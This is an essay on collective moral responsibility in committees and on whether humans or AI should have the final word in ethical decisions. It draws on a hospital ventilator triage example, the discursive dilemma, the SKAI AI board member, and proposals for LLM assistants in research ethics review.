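A committee can also vote on the reasons for a rule, rather than on the rule itself, and let the result follow. This seems more orderly and makes the decision easier to explain. Suppose the chair of the ventilator committee asks members to vote separately on whether the AI system's estimates are reliable and whether a hospital may rank patients by their odds of survival. If both premises pass, the committee will adopt the rule that ranks patients by the estimates.

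| Member | The estimates are reliable | Odds of survival may rank patients | Adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Chaplain | No | Yes | No |
| Community representative | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 1–4 |

Each premise passes 3–2, so the committee adopts a rule that four of its five members think is wrong. The rule would have failed 4–1 in a direct vote. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning, and each member's opinions are consistent.

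When the woman with lung disease dies, the doctor is the only member who can defend the whole rule. The nurse and the lawyer can say they never thought it right to rank patients. The chaplain and the community representative can say they distrusted the estimates, and they were right to.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives every member a degree of responsibility of 1, even the four who opposed the rule. Both premises passed by a single vote, so the committee would not have adopted the rule if any of the five had changed one "yes" to "no". The simple version of the Shapley calculation gives each member a fifth of the responsibility. All five therefore helped cause the rule's adoption, but none did anything obviously wrong, since each honestly answered the question the chair asked.

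### Whether the committee itself can be responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that people can hold the group itself responsible in cases like this one. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. An organised committee can meet all three conditions. Its judgment may also differ from what most of its members think, as the ventilator vote shows, so blaming the committee is not the same as blaming most of its members. Pettit adds that if no one could blame groups, people would have an incentive to organise so that their group did harm for which no individual was at fault.

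One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found failings throughout the company, but the manslaughter prosecutions collapsed. If no employee was responsible, the disaster was a responsibility void, which is an outcome that a group brought about but for which no individual member is responsible.

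Braham and van Hees consider such conclusions too quick in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), and they examined the discursive dilemma in a 2011 article. On their account, a person can be responsible for a decision if another available action would have been better at preventing it. On the ventilator committee, voting against both premises was the best way to block the rule. None of the five members did that, so all five can be responsible and there is no responsibility void.

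This reply would require people to vote dishonestly. The chaplain believes that odds of survival may be used to rank patients, and he could have voted against both premises only by denying that belief. If members answer questions strategically, the committee can no longer learn what they think. But the chaplain did have an honest alternative. Once he saw that both premises were about to pass, he could have told the others that most of them opposed the rule and asked for a vote on it. If he noticed the problem, he shares responsibility for the result because he said nothing.

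Some procedures rule out even strategic voting. Suppose the hospital already has a rule, and the committee agrees to keep it if demand for ventilators and supply have both risen, or if neither has. A member who thinks the rule is dangerous cannot tell how to vote on whether demand has risen until she knows how the vote on supply will go. If the members vote on both questions at once, no member has a safer way to vote, and by Braham and van Hees's own test nobody may be responsible for keeping the rule. A committee can avoid this gap in responsibility by taking a final vote on the rule itself.

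People can also be responsible for what they did or allowed earlier. The ferry company's managers might have been unable to foresee that particular sailing and still be responsible for having tolerated poor safety procedures for years. On the ventilator committee, someone chose to vote by premises, and the others agreed to it. Thompson similarly proposes that large organisations make named people responsible for finding and correcting faults in the organisation's design, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail.

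Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, with different people responsible for different features of the outcome. The premise vote can be described this way, with the nurse and the lawyer answerable for accepting the estimates, the chaplain and the community representative for accepting the ranking of patients, and the doctor for both. But the dead woman's family wants to know why the hospital used this rule, and only the doctor, who accepted both premises, can give them a complete answer that he believes.

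Two formal papers describe what it would take for one person to be clearly responsible every time. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making (2025)* defines a gap as the outcomes for which no member is individually responsible. It proves that when everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no such gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the members' choices select one person who then decides between all the options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making (2025)* proves that any procedure that never spreads responsibility over several people must also be an elected dictatorship. The ventilator committee could elect the doctor to choose the rule, but it would lose most of the benefits of having five members. For most committees, it is better to accept shared responsibility and make each person's part visible.

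Holding the committee responsible as a group has its own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the question of how a group can, without injustice to its other members, bear responsibility for harm that only a few directly caused. If management dissolves the ventilator committee in disgrace, a member who argued against the rule loses her reputation along with those who voted for it. Thompson notes that a court can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers count it as a moral agent, but he objects to blaming only the organisation. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and critics complained that its report left nobody accountable for the government's failure to prevent the attacks.

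It therefore makes sense to hold the ventilator committee responsible in some ways and its members in others. The committee, or the hospital behind it, can apologise, withdraw the rule and pay compensation. Even if it does, we still need to ask what each member knew and did.

### Choosing what to vote on

The binding vote should be on the rule itself. A member who votes for a rule has accepted it as a whole and can't later claim to have endorsed only one of the reasons for it. In the example, voting on the rule would have stopped it, because four members opposed it.

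When the committee votes on the rule itself, its reasons may not fit together. A majority thinks the estimates are reliable and a majority thinks it is acceptable to rank patients by their odds, yet the committee rejects the rule that follows from these two opinions. List and Pettit are right that this is awkward for a body that owes people reasons, and it would be worse for a court, which has to apply the same reasons to later cases. The ventilator committee can manage by explaining honestly that two members objected to ranking patients and two did not trust the estimates.

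An informal vote on the premises is still worth taking before the final vote. From it, the chair would learn that two of the five members doubt the estimates. Whether the estimates are reliable is largely a question of fact, and comparing them with the hospital's records of past patients would settle it better than a 3–2 vote. If the committee had made this comparison before the influenza season, it might have found the error about lung disease.

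### Named and secret ballots

A secret ballot protects members from pressure by colleagues, managers and the public, but it also hides how each member voted. If outsiders know only that a rule passed 3–2, each member has a 3/5 chance of being a supporter. Each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1, so the expected degree for each member is 0.6. A named vote would show that it is 1 for the three supporters and 0 for the two opponents. Secrecy does not change the members' actual responsibility, but it prevents outsiders from telling a careful opponent from a careless supporter.

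A committee can use both secret and named votes. A secret first ballot lets a nurse disagree with the doctor before she knows what he thinks. In the final vote, members should give their names and a sentence or two of reasons. These don't have to be public, and in a case about scarce ventilators there may be good grounds to keep names out of the newspapers. But whoever reviews the decision after a death should be able to see both the names and the reasons.

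### Dissent and abstention

Members who vote against a harmful rule do not help to pass it, and by Chockler and Halpern's measure they have no responsibility for it. They may still be responsible for withholding information. If the chaplain votes against the rule because he noticed the warning about lung disease but tells no one about it, his vote is a weak excuse. The warning could have changed the result, and sharing it would have taken very little effort. If he raises the problem and loses the vote, he has done most of what a member can reasonably do.

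A written dissent is the best evidence of which of these happened. It should state the objection as well as the vote, because a member can oppose a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with the harm it later causes. The nurse voted against ranking patients, but she had accepted the estimates, so her vote does not show that she foresaw a problem with them. Dissenters remain answerable for the committee's procedure. They don't have to defend the rule to the woman's family, but they can explain how the committee reached it and what they said against it.

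The effect of an abstention depends on how votes are counted. The ventilator committee needs three votes out of five to pass a rule, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Suppose instead that a rule needed only a majority of those voting, and that it passed with two members for, one against and two abstaining. Either abstainer could have defeated it by voting no, which would have tied the vote at 2–2. Either supporter could also have defeated it alone, so the abstainers can't claim they had no part in the outcome.

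Some abstentions are justified. A lawyer whose brother needs a ventilator should declare the conflict and leave the vote to the others, as American rules require of members of research ethics committees. A member who thinks there is too little information to decide should ask for a postponement before abstaining. If the committee cannot wait because the influenza season is about to start, abstaining may help to leave the hospital without a rule, and the bedside doctors will have to choose between patients on their own. A member who still abstains owes the hospital a reason, just as the members who voted do.

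## Who should have the last word: the arguments for human final judgment

Suppose the makers of the hospital's AI system correct the error about lung disease, and the system then predicts survival better than any doctor on the staff. It can also process more writing on the ethics of triage than the committee's five members have time to read. The hospital's managers might ask why the committee should vote at all when the system could choose the rule.

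There are at least five arguments for leaving the final judgment to people. Each combines a moral premise with a premise about AI, and the conclusion follows only if both are true.

| Argument | Moral premise | Premise about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Whoever makes the final judgment must be able to give the reasons as their own and take the blame if they judged badly | An AI system can do neither |
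| Source of norms | Only values that someone has chosen and stands behind can justify a moral decision | An AI system cannot choose its own values |
| Dignity | People deserve recognition from whoever decides about their lives | An AI system cannot give it |
| Moral skill | People should keep the ability to make moral judgments, which takes practice | If AI systems decide, people stop practising |
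| Legitimacy | When people disagree about values, those affected must be able to challenge and replace the decision-makers | They can do this to people but not to an AI system |

If they succeed, some of these arguments show that a person should judge every decision, while others show only that people should choose the values that software then applies.

### Giving reasons as one's own

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, apply the argument from answerability to doctors. They start from the work of Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher who held that medicine has a moral purpose of its own, the good of the sick person, to which doctors publicly commit themselves. Pellegrino divided a clinical judgment into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two.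 Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the third needs a moral agent, meaning someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and takes responsibility, and that AI systems do none of these things.

One argument for human final judgment is that a doctor has to justify applying general knowledge to a particular person and respond to that person's suffering. The doctor also needs the practical wisdom to notice when following a standard protocol would deprive a patient of dignity.

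Rivelli argues that only a person can assert an argument. An LLM can display one, and it may be persuasive, but nobody has yet vouched for it. If the lawyer tells the dead woman's family that the rule was fair because it saved the most lives, they can ask the lawyer whether she would accept it for her own brother, and they can blame her if she never believed what she said.

One objection is that doctors already rely on laboratories, specialists and protocols that they cannot check. Omeljančiuk et al. answer that each human contributor can in principle explain their part, and colleagues can question or overrule it. If an opaque AI system shapes the result, nobody may be able to work out why that result was reached. This is a good reason to distrust opaque systems, but some systems are easy to inspect, such as a survival score that adds up points for age and blood pressure, and an experienced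 doctor may be unable to explain a hunch.

It is also unclear whether the person who answers for a decision has to be the one who made it. The hospital's director could let the AI system choose the ventilator rule and announce that she will take the blame if it goes wrong. People could fairly blame her if she chose the system recklessly. But if the family asked why the rule was right, she could only tell them that the system is usually right about such things. To say more, she would have to study the system's reasons and decide whether she accepted them, and then she would be making the final judgment herself.

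The need for somebody to blame supports having a responsible person somewhere in the process, but the need for reasons supports the stronger claim that a person must judge the rule itself.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that when a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could choose targets they did not expect, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to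 use such weapons.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues see a similar gap in hospitals, where people expect doctors to answer for systems that the doctors can neither inspect nor control.

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when somebody is at fault, it is the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. In their view, the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine falls short of the control needed to keep its risks acceptable.

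The woman's death could fit their account. If the system's makers tested it on too few people with lung disease, they are to blame, and if the committee ignored a warning, its members are to blame too. If everyone took reasonable care and still missed the error, her death was a terrible accident and no one is to blame. It can be hard to prove which of these happened, but that is a problem of evidence.

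This debate leaves open who should make the final judgment. If Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right, people can be responsible even when the AI decides. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, adding a human vote doesn't close the responsibility gap unless the voter understands enough to judge the AI's recommendation. A member who approves a recommendation she can't check gives the public someone to blame, but she has little more control over the decision than Sparrow's commander has over an autonomous weapon.

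Another way to fill the gap is to hold the AI system itself responsible, as Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's framework does for some errors. List and Pettit's conditions for holding a group responsible make this harder to dismiss, because they don't include consciousness. If a committee can be responsible without a mind of its own, perhaps a capable AI system could be too.

Committee members, though, can feel guilt and change how they work, and their institution can pay compensation. Current AI systems have no money or reputation of their own to lose. Blaming an AI system does little for the family and may distract them from the company that built it and the hospital that bought it.

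### Where the values come from

Rivelli bases his case for human control on what he calls the Ethical No-Free-Lunch principle. Under this principle, an AI system's output cannot justify a moral claim by itself, so people must supply the values and take responsibility for them. He gives three arguments for the principle and holds that even if one or two fail, the rest are enough to support it.

The first argument comes from David Hume, who pointed out that facts about how things are don't by themselves tell us how they ought to be. An AI system's training data might show that most hospitals give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, but it doesn't follow that a particular hospital should. The data also contain many rival moral theories, and Rivelli argues that a machine has no basis for choosing between them until a person makes that choice.

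The second uses the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning. Suppose an AI system has studied a committee's past decisions and must now judge four new cases, each of which is either acceptable or unacceptable. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of right answers. Without some assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, the past decisions rule out none of them. Averaged over all 16, the number of cases that any method of prediction gets right is

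$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{4} k\binom{4}{k} = 2,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. To do better, the system needs an assumption that fits the problem, called an inductive bias. Rivelli argues that in ethics these assumptions involve values. If the committee has always favoured patients who were both younger and likelier to survive, the system needs some assumption to decide which of the two matters when they conflict.

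Third, Rivelli argues that getting from a general norm to a particular action needs judgment from people who are part of the situation. For example, a doctor cannot tell from the norm "save the most lives" whether to take a ventilator from a patient who is improving slowly.

The first two arguments show at most that people must supply values at some point, which they could do when they design the system or give it instructions. People face the same difficulties. The chaplain learned his values from his parents and his church, and he needs assumptions to apply them to new cases. He can reflect on those values and take responsibility for them, but this is again a point about answerability.

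Only the third argument directly concerns the last step, and it is the least secure, because how well a machine can fit a norm to a situation is partly an empirical question. It also supports the bedside doctor's judgment more than the committee's, because the committee chooses its rule before the influenza season, when none of the patients has arrived.

The hospital could therefore have the committee choose the goal of saving the most lives and let software rank the patients. Rivelli himself would allow a fixed algorithm to control an important process once people had checked and approved it. He says anyone who rejects his principle must either give up on accountability or treat current or near-future AI systems as moral agents. But people could remain accountable for choosing and supervising a system that settles individual cases.

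People still have a good reason to judge the rule as well as the goal. The members might agree to save the most lives and then discover that the rule turns away nearly everyone with a particular disability. Some of them would probably then want to change the goal, but they would have had no chance to discover this effect if they had approved only the goal.

### What patients deserve from whoever decides

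Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that leaving a life-changing decision to an AI system would degrade the dignity of both the person it concerns and the person who should have made it, even if the system reached the same conclusions as human experts.

The first part of Susienka's argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, she thinks that person deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for them. The decision-maker must endorse the decision and feel its seriousness, which she calls bearing the moral weight. A judge who only reads out a sentence that software has chosen does not do this.

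The second part concerns the judge. Susienka borrows the term "effective responsibility" from John Dewey, who thought a democracy breaks down when people feel their contribution doesn't matter. She fears that people who hand over hard decisions to AI will stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society and will lose abilities they need to live well.

One objection is that a patient may care more about surviving than about who decides. Susienka avoids this problem by supposing that the AI and the experts agree. If the AI would save more lives, insisting on human decisions would give patients recognition, but some of them would die as a result. She accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased judges might reasonably prefer a machine. She still argues for a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and would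 leave the limits of that right to public debate.

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others like them, and she claims that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. That claim is too strong, because an 80 per cent chance of survival is a good reason to expect a particular patient to live, and doctors rely on such figures constantly. A human committee that ranks patients by their chances also treats them as members of a statistical group. If that is disrespectful, a human vote will not fix it, because the problem is the rule used to rank them.

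Her argument also implies obligations for committees. She writes that people miss out on recognition when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody acknowledges having it. This happens when every member relies on someone else to judge the rule. A member who voted for the rule could instead meet the woman's family, explain why, and listen to their objections. The family might still think the decision was wrong, but they would have met someone who had considered how the rule could harm people like her.

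### Keeping the ability to judge

In *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, Iannuccilli (2025) draws on two philosophers to explain what people might lose if they stopped making moral decisions. Hannah Arendt thought that people always face particular situations for which they have no ready-made criteria, so to judge well they have to think the matter through in a kind of conversation with themselves. Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills come from practice and worries about "moral deskilling". She thinks that even if machines could direct everyone towards the most just and compassionate results, people who could not act well without them would be diminished.

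A practical reason to worry about deskilling is that committee members who have lost the habit of judging may not notice when an AI system gives bad advice. A deeper reason, from Vallor, is that the ability to act justly is valuable in itself, so losing it would be bad even if the AI never made a mistake.

This is hard to defend as a reason to accept worse decisions about patients, though. If a hospital let the committee choose a rule that would lead to more deaths so that its members could practise, it would be using patients for the members' moral education. Members could practise on invented or past cases instead.

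A defender of the argument might reply that practice without consequences is a poor substitute. Iannuccilli argues that people who leave their choices to AI miss what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change what a person understands or cares about. Feeling sick about his decisions may have taught the surgeon on the Seattle committee something that no exercise could have, but it doesn't follow that he made better decisions because of it.

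The evidence on skill is also indirect. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research on the risk that doctors who over-rely on AI will lose the skills they need to recognise its errors, and that junior doctors will never acquire them. These are mainly clinical skills, and a committee that votes on one rule a year gives its members little practice in moral judgment. Preserving moral skill is a good reason not to hand every moral decision to AI, but it only weakly supports leaving any particular decision to humans.

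AI might also help people practise judgment. Iannuccilli used an LLM to build a simulated procedure for allocating intensive-care beds. The user writes down her first thoughts, compares three options, waits for a timer and explains her choice. She must then ask herself whether she was judging or just following the AI. Iannuccilli presents the procedure as an illustration and did not test whether it improves judgment.

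### Disagreement and the power to replace decision-makers

Some people in the hospital's town want to save the most lives, some want a lottery and others want to favour the young. No argument is likely to persuade them all. The people who lose may still accept the decision if they were given reasons and a chance to object, and if they can try to change the decision or replace the people who made it.

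A prediction of what the town would probably choose cannot replace this process. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding as writing that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. The same is true of a hospital rule. An AI system that has learned from past decisions may correctly predict that the committee will favour patients with the best chances of survival, but a patient can still ask whether it should.

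Human committees may not be very accountable either. Hospital managers chose the five members, and patients cannot vote them out. An AI system may even be easier to replace than a respected doctor who has served for twenty years, because managers can switch it off. They can also test it on disputed cases far more often than any committee would tolerate.

Someone must still decide whether an objection justifies changing the system. If the AI system decided this too, people could challenge it only through the system itself. Legitimacy therefore requires people to keep control over the system and the values it applies, though this does not require a human vote in every patient's case.

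A human committee also has to earn legitimacy for its decisions. Rivelli considers the objection that experts working with AI will look like an elite, and suggests adding a citizens' panel or inviting public comments before the final vote. The ventilator committee could publish its draft rule in the autumn and ask patients' groups for comments. The community representative would then have better evidence of public opinion than her own guess.

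The argument for human final judgment would be weaker if the public wanted machines to decide. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She sees this as a sign of how little people trust each other and their institutions. The respondents may also have thought that software would do a better job. Either way, citizens who handed over a decision would need to keep the power to take it back.

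### The case against a human last word

People are inconsistent, and the same committee might choose a different rule after a long shift or under a different chair. Omeljančiuk and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have limited memory, rely on intuition and can settle on a diagnosis too early. They add that when doctors use AI, these weaknesses reappear as a tendency to rely too much on its output. That is a reason to be careful with AI, but it also weakens the case for giving humans the last word. If people are bad at checking an AI system, giving them the power to overrule it may add little protection.

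AI systems can also be biased. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people in the American justice system will reoffend. It more often wrongly predicted that Black people would reoffend and that white people would not. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much of the dispute depends on how one defines fairness. Both committees and software have faults, so to tell which decides better, we would need to compare their decisions on the same cases. For moral questions, there may be no agreed answers to score those decisions against.

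Where there is a right answer, a short calculation shows when a human last word helps. Suppose an AI system is wrong with probability $e$. People overturn its wrong recommendations with probability $h$, replacing them with right ones, and they overturn its right recommendations with probability $f$. The chance of a wrong result is then

$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f.$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f.$$

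If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people catch half its errors, they improve the results only if they overturn fewer than one in 18 of its correct recommendations. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they must overturn fewer than one in 198, so people can more easily make the results worse by overruling a more accurate system.

This is a strong argument against letting the committee change survival estimates on a hunch. Omeljančiuk and colleagues agree that a doctor who refuses, without good reason, to use a tool that reduces errors is failing professionally. They hold that greater accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool, but not to defer to it. That duty may be too weak for survival estimates, since a doctor who consults a more accurate system and then ignores it for no good reason will make more mistakes. Their position is more convincing for the choice between holding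 a lottery and giving priority to those with the best chances of survival, because accurate figures do not settle that choice.

Giving someone the last word can also be unfair to them. Susienka quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe by Karen Yeung, who warned that people supervising automated systems may become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and these people absorb the blame for failures even though they have only partial control. If managers give the ventilator committee ten minutes to approve a long brief, and make clear they expect a yes, they are protecting themselves by exposing the members to blame.

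Omeljančiuk and colleagues rightly conclude from this that a doctor who cannot decline an AI recommendation cannot sensibly be held responsible for what follows. A committee needs enough time and information to judge the system's rule, and it must be able to reject the rule without punishment. If the hospital won't provide these things, it would be more honest for its managers to say they have adopted the rule and take responsibility for that choice themselves.

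### What better AI would change

The objection to opaque systems would disappear if AI systems could reliably explain their results. The practical worry about deskilling would shrink if the systems rarely made mistakes. Rivelli's third argument would weaken if they proved good at applying general norms to unusual situations.

To overcome the rest of the answerability argument, an AI system would have to hold values of its own, stand by its reasons and be a fitting target of blame. More accurate or better explained answers would not be enough. Omeljančiuk and colleagues doubt that more data or a better design could ever produce such an agent. They may be right, but the failings of present systems can't prove it, and it isn't clear what evidence would.

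Susienka thinks even a machine able to bear the moral weight of a decision would lack the relationships that give people duties to one another. This would be a reason to leave decisions to a patient's own doctor. It is a weaker reason to leave them to a committee of strangers, although the members' role gives them duties to patients and they may one day need a ventilator themselves.

Vallor's deeper reason would still apply even if AI were perfect, because it concerns what happens to people who stop making decisions. Much of the argument from legitimacy would still apply too, since people would still disagree about values and want to be able to change their rules. But neither argument requires people to decide every case. The arguments that progress in AI would weaken least mostly support human control over values and rules. The case for human judgment in each decision depends more on what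 AI systems still cannot do.

### Giving the AI a vote

An AI system could also have one vote on a committee where people hold most of the votes. Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund, has tried something like this with its AI board member.

Samruk-Kazyna presented the system, called SKAI, in October 2025 as a "digital independent member". It uses a Kazakh language model and analyses the fund's internal documents, including board decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, then chairman of the fund's management board, said technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

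The fund's later documents are less clear about SKAI's role. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI as one of eight members but counts only four independent directors, all of them people. The appendix on digitalisation in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* records that SKAI took part in six board meetings but does not mention a vote. But BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a news report, quotes the fund's head of digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, as saying that SKAI gave an opinion on each item and, like the other members, voted in favour of practically all of them. If the votes were that one-sided, SKAI's vote probably changed nothing. Fergana News had asked at the start whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

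The appointment may also be unlawful. The law firm Unicase points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that under Kazakh company law only a natural person (a human being) can be a board member, and asks who would sign SKAI's ballot in a written vote. In January 2026, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, a shareholders' association published a reply from the financial regulator confirming that the rule applies to every joint-stock company. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. The fund's list of board members, which includes a director who joined in April 2026, still includes SKAI. Unicase contrasts SKAI with Aiden Insight, an AI system that an Abu Dhabi investment company made a board observer.

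Suppose the hospital gave its AI system a sixth vote on the ventilator committee, so that a rule needed four votes out of six. If three of the five people supported a rule, the AI system's vote would settle the matter. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this would be

$$\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{10}{32} \approx 31\%.$$

The AI system would therefore in effect make the final judgment in nearly a third of votes, even though five of the six members were people. If it voted no, the hospital would reject a rule that most of the human members wanted, and neither side could fully explain why. The two members who opposed the rule could give their reasons, but those reasons had persuaded only a minority. A human member could take responsibility for the AI system's vote only by deciding whether to agree with it, which would give that member two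 votes.

Samruk-Kazyna expected SKAI to make the board's decisions better informed and more transparent. A committee can get these benefits from an AI system's analysis without giving the system a vote. It can ask the system whether a draft rule fits the committee's past decisions, publish the answer and discuss any conflict before voting. A committee worried about ties can give its chair a casting vote and require her to explain how she used it.

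## Choosing which work to give the AI

An AI system without a vote can still do tasks ranging from spotting a missing page in an application to recommending a rule. A committee can hand over a task fairly safely if its members can check the result without first settling a moral question. For example, they can check whether a consent form mentions a drug's known side effects by reading the form and the safety data. Whether the drug's potential benefits justify those side effects is a moral question, so a committee that asks software to weigh them has given away part of its judgment, even if it votes afterwards.

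Many tasks fall between these examples. A summary of a forty-page application may contain only facts, but whoever writes it decides which facts the members see.

### An assistant for research ethics committees

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes that research ethics committees develop their own LLMs to make review faster and more consistent. Committees interpret the same regulations differently, and one study may get a full discussion while a very similar one gets hardly any. Committees also tend to lack searchable records of past decisions. Staff shortages add to the delays. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes Joel Seah, who helped write the proposal, as saying that some American IRB offices consist of one person.

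The committee would start with an existing general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further to adjust some of its internal weights so that its output resembles the new material. The model would be trained first on regulations and published work on research review, and then on the institution's own files, such as past applications, decision letters, minutes and policies. Where confidentiality matters, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest a smaller open model that runs on the institution's own servers.

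The model would also use retrieval-augmented generation, a method for looking up documents. Software turns each document into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, finds the passages closest to a question, and gives them to the model along with the question. For a committee, the practical advantage over fine-tuning is that members can open and read a retrieved passage, and staff can replace it when the rule changes. A rule the model learned in training may be out of date, and an answer based on it is hard to trace to a particular document. Current regulations therefore belong in the retrieval library, even if the model has also been trained on them.

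The finished system would screen applications, write a preliminary report on each, compare draft decisions with earlier ones, and answer members' questions during meetings. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would leave hard judgment calls and the final decision to people. But each of the AI's jobs can turn from clerical help into judgment well before the committee votes.

### Where help turns into judgment

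The software screens each application for problems such as missing information in the consent form or confusing jargon, which a staff member can confirm in a minute. It would also propose whether the study should get a discussion by the full committee, a faster "expedited" review, or an exemption. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, told Kusterbeck that this kind of classification is a low-risk, high-reward use of AI.

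Letting software decide which studies need full committee review is riskier than it looks, because members may never see a dangerous study that the software wrongly exempts, and so can't correct the mistake. Wrongly sending them a harmless study takes only half an hour of their time. A sensible rule would let software raise the level of review by itself but require a person to read the application before anyone lowers it.

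The preliminary report would summarise the study, identify relevant guidelines and precedents, and give a "tentative risk–benefit assessment". Suppose a new drug might relieve severe pain but causes temporary confusion in one volunteer in fifty. The report can include both facts, with a source for each. But if it also includes a judgment that the benefit justifies the risk, the AI has answered the committee's central question, even if the answer is labelled tentative. The committee could ask for the list of risks and benefits without the assessment.

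Consistency checks also range from the clerical to the moral. Software can point out differences between the study that a funder approved and the one that the researchers submitted. It can also compare the committee's draft decision with the committee's earlier ones, which is harder. Suppose the committee once let researchers pay students £200 to spend a weekend in a sleep laboratory, and now another team wants to pay homeless people the same amount. The software can find the earlier decision, but the members have to judge whether the two cases are alike, which depends on whether £200 puts unfair pressure on someone with nowhere to sleep. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want an inconsistency to prompt the committee to justify its decision or reconsider it. The members should also ask whether the earlier decision was wrong.

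During a meeting, a member might ask the system for the rules on research with children, and then ask whether a particular study treats children fairly. The system answers both questions in the same confident prose, so the members have to notice for themselves that the second answer is advice.

### Training a model on a committee's past

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that their approach eases worries that general LLMs are inaccurate, lack human empathy and judgment, and know too little about local conditions. The argument about local conditions is convincing, since a model with access to a hospital's policies has information that a general model lacks.

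The argument about empathy is much weaker. They say that a model trained on past decisions has learned from examples of human empathy and judgment, but they also complain that committees often fail to record their reasons adequately. The examples are documents, so if the minutes don't record why a worried mother's letter changed the members' minds, the model can't learn the reason from the minutes.

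The model may also learn a committee's prejudices. Grohmann (2025) notes in *EthicAlly* that some social scientists suspect medical committees of bias against qualitative research, such as interview studies. A model trained on such a committee's refusals might learn to treat interviews as a warning sign. If the committee later became fairer, the consistency check could flag its fairer decisions as departures from precedent.

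Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose auditing the system regularly by comparing its output with the committee's final decisions, and using the differences to train it further. But the members would have read the output before deciding. If they suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, there will be few differences and the system will seem more accurate than it is. A committee could avoid this by reviewing every tenth application without AI and comparing its decisions with the system's output afterwards.

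Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. Her AI prototype, EthicAlly, helps social scientists and humanities researchers before they submit an application. A researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal, and within about a minute receives a report on matters such as consent, confidentiality and cultural sensitivity. The committee should then get better applications, which its members review as usual, without any AI.

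EthicAlly leaves the final judgment entirely with people, but it gives each proposal a risk score from 1 to 5. Researchers may treat a low score as permission, although the website tells them to consult their committee. Grohmann notes that an LLM can interpret the same proposal slightly differently each time. A researcher could therefore rerun the check until the score improved, without changing the study.

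### Tests on research applications

Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan tested four LLMs on seven research case studies in 2024. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, each model found several ethical issues in each case, but there were also important omissions. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan report in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024) that using several prompts improved the answers on whether a placebo was suitable, what risks participants faced and how researchers could reduce them. They recommend LLMs as an additional tool for screening proposals.

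A committee should worry more about problems the software misses than about false alarms. A member can read the protocol and dismiss a mistaken objection to a placebo, but the report gives the member no reason to check a dangerous placebo that the software overlooked.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a narrower test. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot six clinical trial applications and 32 standard queries. The models had to check whether the participant information sheets met the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

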